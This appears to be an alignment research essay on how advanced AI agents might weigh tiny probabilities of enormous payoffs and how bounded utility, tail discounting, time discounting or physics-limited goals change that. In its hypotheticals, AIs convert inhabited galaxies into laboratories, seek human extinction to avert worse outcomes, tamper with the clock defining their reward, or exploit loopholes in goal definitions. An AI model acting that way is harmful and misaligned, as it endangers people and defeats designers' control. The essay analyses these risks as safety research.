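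A capable agent might remove the ceiling on its utility if it came to see the ceiling as a mistake, though Forethought sees no obvious reason why it would. The agent still maximizes expected utility, so the usual arguments about agents that trade themselves into a loss don't apply to it. Many risk-averse agents would refuse a gamble once but accept a long series of them, because wins and losses tend to average out. But if an agent with this utility function dislikes each of several independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole set. This is reassuring if the agent has copies in billions of galaxies, each deciding whether to experiment. Real AIs could only approximate the function, however, and the approximation might not be as stable.

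Doubt about what to value is a more serious threat. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) consider an agent that treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that its utility function is a weighted sum of the candidate utility functions it takes seriously. If one of them has no ceiling, neither does the sum. Suppose the agent gives a weight of one in a million to a utility function that counts endowments without limit. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10¹²⁰ endowments then contributes 10⁹⁴ to its expected utility, and the ceilings on the other candidates make no difference. An agent that always acts on the theory of value it finds most plausible would avoid this problem, but one instructed to work out what people value and hedge between the answers might not.

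Forethought's function also has no floor. In one example, an AI with $\alpha$ at 0.01 wants to make blue paperclips and prevent red ones. It gives up a near-certainty of arbitrarily many blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximizing welfare, since such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something even worse. Adding a floor would limit the influence of threats, but it would imply that additional years of bad life eventually stop making things worse, which Beckstead and Thomas find especially hard to believe.

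### Spare resources

The limit of $p/\alpha$ assumes that the agent always has another use for its resources. Suppose an agent only wants one particular diamond to survive. One planet is plenty for this, so it would first use its spare galaxies to protect the diamond in ordinary ways. Once it had no ordinary protection left to add, a 10⁻²⁰ chance that new physics would remove some remaining danger would be better than nothing, and the agent might turn every spare galaxy into laboratories.

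Forethought also argues that a flattening utility function determines which gambles an agent prefers, but not how hard it works. An AI with a utility of 0.999999 out of a possible 1 might work as hard for the last millionth as it did for the first half.

The ceiling limits how much risk to the diamond the agent accepts. It wouldn't run an experiment with a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the diamond to make the diamond 10⁻²⁰ safer. But it would still be wasteful with everything else, so its extreme care with the diamond wouldn't protect anyone living in the other galaxies. A small penalty for using resources would prevent this waste if it outweighed the 10⁻²⁰ gain.

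A ceiling can also make an agent care about different long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that its past was horrible. If the past was good, the world is already so close to the ceiling that further improvements hardly count. A policy that would help only a few people, and only if the past was horrible, could therefore rank above one that would help everyone if it was good. Similarly, if $\alpha$ is 20 per endowment, an extra kilogram of diamond is worth about 500 million times as much to an agent with no diamond as to one that has turned its whole endowment into diamond. If the second agent saw a one-in-a-million chance that all its diamond was an illusion, it would care nearly 500 times as much about an extra kilogram in that case as in the case where the diamond was real. It might therefore work hard to find out whether it lived in a simulation.

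### Ignoring tiny chances

Another rule is to treat any outcome below some probability threshold as impossible. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a 1714 letter. If the threshold is 10⁻¹⁵, the agent spends nothing on Salamon's 10⁻²⁰ chance, whatever the payoff.

As Beckstead and Thomas explain, the answer depends on how the agent groups outcomes. Suppose the diamond agent can't predict exactly how many carbon atoms its diamonds will contain, and 10³⁰ totals are equally likely. Each total has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so the agent would have to ignore every possible result of making diamond. The same problem arises with new physics. If a million competing theories each have a credence of 10⁻²⁰, the agent ignores each one, but the chance that one of them is true is 10⁻¹⁴, above the threshold. The agent could also ignore a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of disaster in each experiment and then run 10¹⁷ experiments,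 which would almost certainly destroy it.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the worst and best extremes, each with a total probability equal to the threshold. It compares actions by the expected value of the rest, and uses the extremes only to break ties. The agent's choice no longer depends on how finely it divides its outcomes, and the 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10²⁰⁰ copies still has almost no influence.

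But tail discounting also makes an agent ignore unlikely disasters. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the agent would accept a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of losing everything to save one gram of matter. The gram is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁵ of its endowment, so an expected-value maximizer with no larger payoff to consider would refuse.

The agent's behaviour also changes abruptly at the threshold, so it could ignore extreme physics for a billion years and then start investing in it after one telescope reading. Suppose some evidence would raise its credence in new physics from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴. The chance of finding such evidence can't be more than one in a million, because the agent's average future credence has to equal its present one. But if the agent did find it, with a payoff of 10³⁰ endowments and a research productivity of 100, it would go from spending nothing to spending about 41% of its endowment.

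### Timid and reckless agents

Every rule for weighing chances against payoffs has some unattractive consequence. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then to swap that for a 0.1% lower chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

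They show that any theory must have at least one of these properties:

- It is *reckless*, meaning it would give up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- It is *timid*, meaning it sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff because its probability would fall slightly.
- It is *non-transitive*, meaning it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

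We can offer the same swaps to an optimizer that starts with one endowment. After about 46,000 swaps its chance of winning is 10⁻²⁰, as in Salamon's example.

| Rule | When the agent stops | What it has then |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value without a ceiling | Never | Almost certainly nothing |
| $u = 1 - e^{-w}$ | After one swap | A 99.9% chance of 10 endowments |
| Tail discounting, threshold 10⁻¹⁵ | After about 34,500 swaps | A 10⁻¹⁵ chance of 10³⁴'⁵⁰⁰ endowments |

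The agent with a ceiling ends up with something useful, but it refuses to swap a 99.9% chance of ten endowments for a 99.8% chance of a hundred. An agent that uses tail discounting accepts about three quarters of the swaps that lead to a chance of 10⁻²⁰.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks it is more plausible to follow the tiny chances than to ignore them. He discounts the intuition that this is absurd because people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. For example, jurors are just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of being a false positive as with a one-in-a-million chance. He also argues that people who refuse such gambles must let their choices depend on things they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. If total value has a ceiling, the amount of good in the distant past helps determine how much more can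 be added.

Forethought's function partly avoids this objection. Adding the same amount of ancient diamond to every outcome shrinks all differences in utility by the same factor, so the agent's choices don't change. They can still change if the amount of distant diamond correlates with the result of the gamble, as in Beckstead and Thomas's version of the objection.

Recklessness has its own drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas describe a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless agent would give up any prize it won for another turn. They also show that, on weak assumptions, reckless agents prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. In one of their examples, people who have reached the limits of technology are nearly certain, correctly, that infinite payoffs are impossible. They can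 build a utopia or research infinite payoffs. If they are obsessed with infinity, they keep spending almost everything on the research, even as they become more certain that it will fail.

An agent with no ceiling on its utility might be unable to rank its options. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson discusses a gamble whose expected value is the sum $1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \dots$, which can come to any total depending on the order of its terms. He argues that the value of the future plausibly has a similar distribution, in which case ordinary expected value can't compare any two actions. He proposes a stronger theory that extends expected value and stays neutral about risk, so it isn't designed to remove the pull of tiny chances.

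Timidity seems easier for an AI designer to accept than recklessness. A timid optimizer might miss opportunities it ought to take, but a reckless one could turn an inhabited universe into laboratories. This is a reason to build the timid agent even if Wilkinson is right about which gamble is better.

### Discounting the future

An agent that discounts the future at 10% a year multiplies the value of anything that happens $t$ years from now by $0.9^t$, so the longer research takes, the less its results are worth to the agent. Suppose the agent could either use its whole endowment immediately or spend it on research that is sure to find the new physics if it exists. The table shows how long the research could take and still be worthwhile if the agent's credence that the new physics exists is 10⁻²⁰.

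| Payoff, in endowments | Discounting at 10% a year | Discounting at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 219 years | 2,300 years |
| 10¹²⁰ | 2,200 years | 23,000 years |
| A googolplex | 2 × 10¹⁰¹ years | 2 × 10¹⁰² years |

A 10% discount would therefore rule out the Planck-energy ring for the first two payoffs, since the ring would be 2,600 light-years around and a single lap would take 2,600 years. It wouldn't rule out faster experiments. As in the earlier example of the 100 ideas, the discount also gives the agent less reason to spend time making its experiments safer.

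Discounting makes almost all of the agent's ordinary endowment worthless too. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so the agent would multiply the value of any diamond made there by less than 10⁻¹¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. It would also care very little about slow disasters. It would accept the destruction of everything 300 years from now for an immediate gain of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the total value.

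The rule can also make an agent interested in exotic physics, as it did for the earlier agent that looked for a way back to the past. In the 2011 talk, Salamon suggested an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, because escaping would take more than a second. But if its designers define time by a clock, the AI may tamper with the clock. If they find a more robust definition, it may spend all its time trying to invent a time machine to return to when rewards counted for more.

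The incentive can be enormous if the agent measures time from a fixed date and the formula also covers earlier dates. Anything it did 1,000 years before that date would count $0.9^{-1000}$, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, times as much as the same thing done on that date. Even if the agent gave time travel a probability of only 10⁻²⁰, the expected gain would be about 6 × 10²⁵ times what it could achieve at the fixed date.

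Designers could prevent this by giving no value to anything before the present, or by discounting according to the time the agent has experienced. But an agent that discounted in the second way would have a reason to slow its clock, which relativity already allows. On a ship travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light, about one year passes for every ten outside, so the agent could leave machines to do the research and return when they had finished.

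### Goals that stop at a known theory

The agent's goal could instead count only outcomes that a known effective theory, such as the Core Theory of everyday physics, can describe. Diamond would count because the theory covers carbon atoms and their bonds. How much this helps depends on what the speculative payoff is.

| Speculative payoff | Whether the goal counts it |
|---|---|
| A vacuum state with different particles | No |
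| Minds made of unknown matter | No |
| Endless computation, valued for itself | Only if ordinary matter performs it |
| Diamond in a baby universe with our particles | Yes, unless the goal excludes disconnected regions |
| Ordinary matter or energy obtained through new physics | Yes |

The rule limits what the agent wants but not how the agent gets it. If Salamon's 10²⁰⁰ genomes are made of ordinary atoms, every copy counts and the pull is as strong as before. The Core Theory puts no limit on how many atoms there can be.

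A stricter goal would count only outcomes that come about entirely through known physics. The agent would then have no use for new physics, but the restriction is hard to state. Dark matter isn't part of the Core Theory, and its gravity helped form the galaxies. Read literally, the goal would exclude any diamond made from matter in those galaxies. The designers would have to say how much unknown physics an outcome's history may contain, and the agent might find a loophole in their answer.

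Outcomes the theory can't describe also need a score. Zero works well for a diamond maximizer, which would avoid vacuum decay because it would lose its diamond. But zero is the best possible score for an agent that wants to minimize suffering. If life inside the new vacuum state didn't count, vacuum decay would look like a perfect solution. The restriction could therefore make a harmless-sounding goal much more dangerous.

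### Whether an advanced AI would maximize expected utility

All this matters less if advanced AIs don't maximize expected utility. The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the usual argument that they will. That argument is that agents that don't maximize expected utility are liable to make self-defeating choices, and that sufficiently advanced AIs won't make such choices.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) rejects this argument, partly because the theorem behind it needs four assumptions about an agent's preferences, and nobody has shown that violating one of them, continuity, leads to a guaranteed loss. Continuity says, roughly, that a small enough change in probability can't outweigh a fixed difference in outcomes. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% chance, a 0.1% chance, and so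 on without end. An agent that gives infinite value to some discovery in physics could behave this way. So even if competition removes every agent that others can reliably exploit, it might leave some that are more strongly influenced by tiny chances than an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

Bales also doubts that advanced AIs would avoid every form of exploitation. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. Perfect consistency takes a lot of computation, and an adversary could still use fraud or threats against a perfectly consistent agent.

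His last objection is that we can describe any behaviour as maximizing expected utility if we are free to choose the utility function. An agent that never runs a physics experiment could give high utility to not running one. So we can't tell whether an AI would build a Planck-energy collider just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility.

The reply is that the pull doesn't require perfect maximization, and a rough approximation could be enough. If an agent underestimated Salamon's 10⁻²⁰ chance by a factor of a million, it would still expect 10¹⁷⁴ copies. Bales allows that pressure to avoid exploitation may push AIs towards approximating expected-utility maximizers, especially in situations they are likely to meet. The last objection no longer applies once we specify what the agent values, such as the amount of diamond, and Bales accepts that the theory becomes informative when we can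 limit the possible utility functions.

An AI that approximately maximizes expected utility in business and engineering might not do so when deciding whether to pursue a 10⁻²⁰ chance of new physics. No adversary is likely to exploit its attitude to such small chances, so there would be little pressure to make that attitude consistent. The AI might round those chances down to zero or never consider them.
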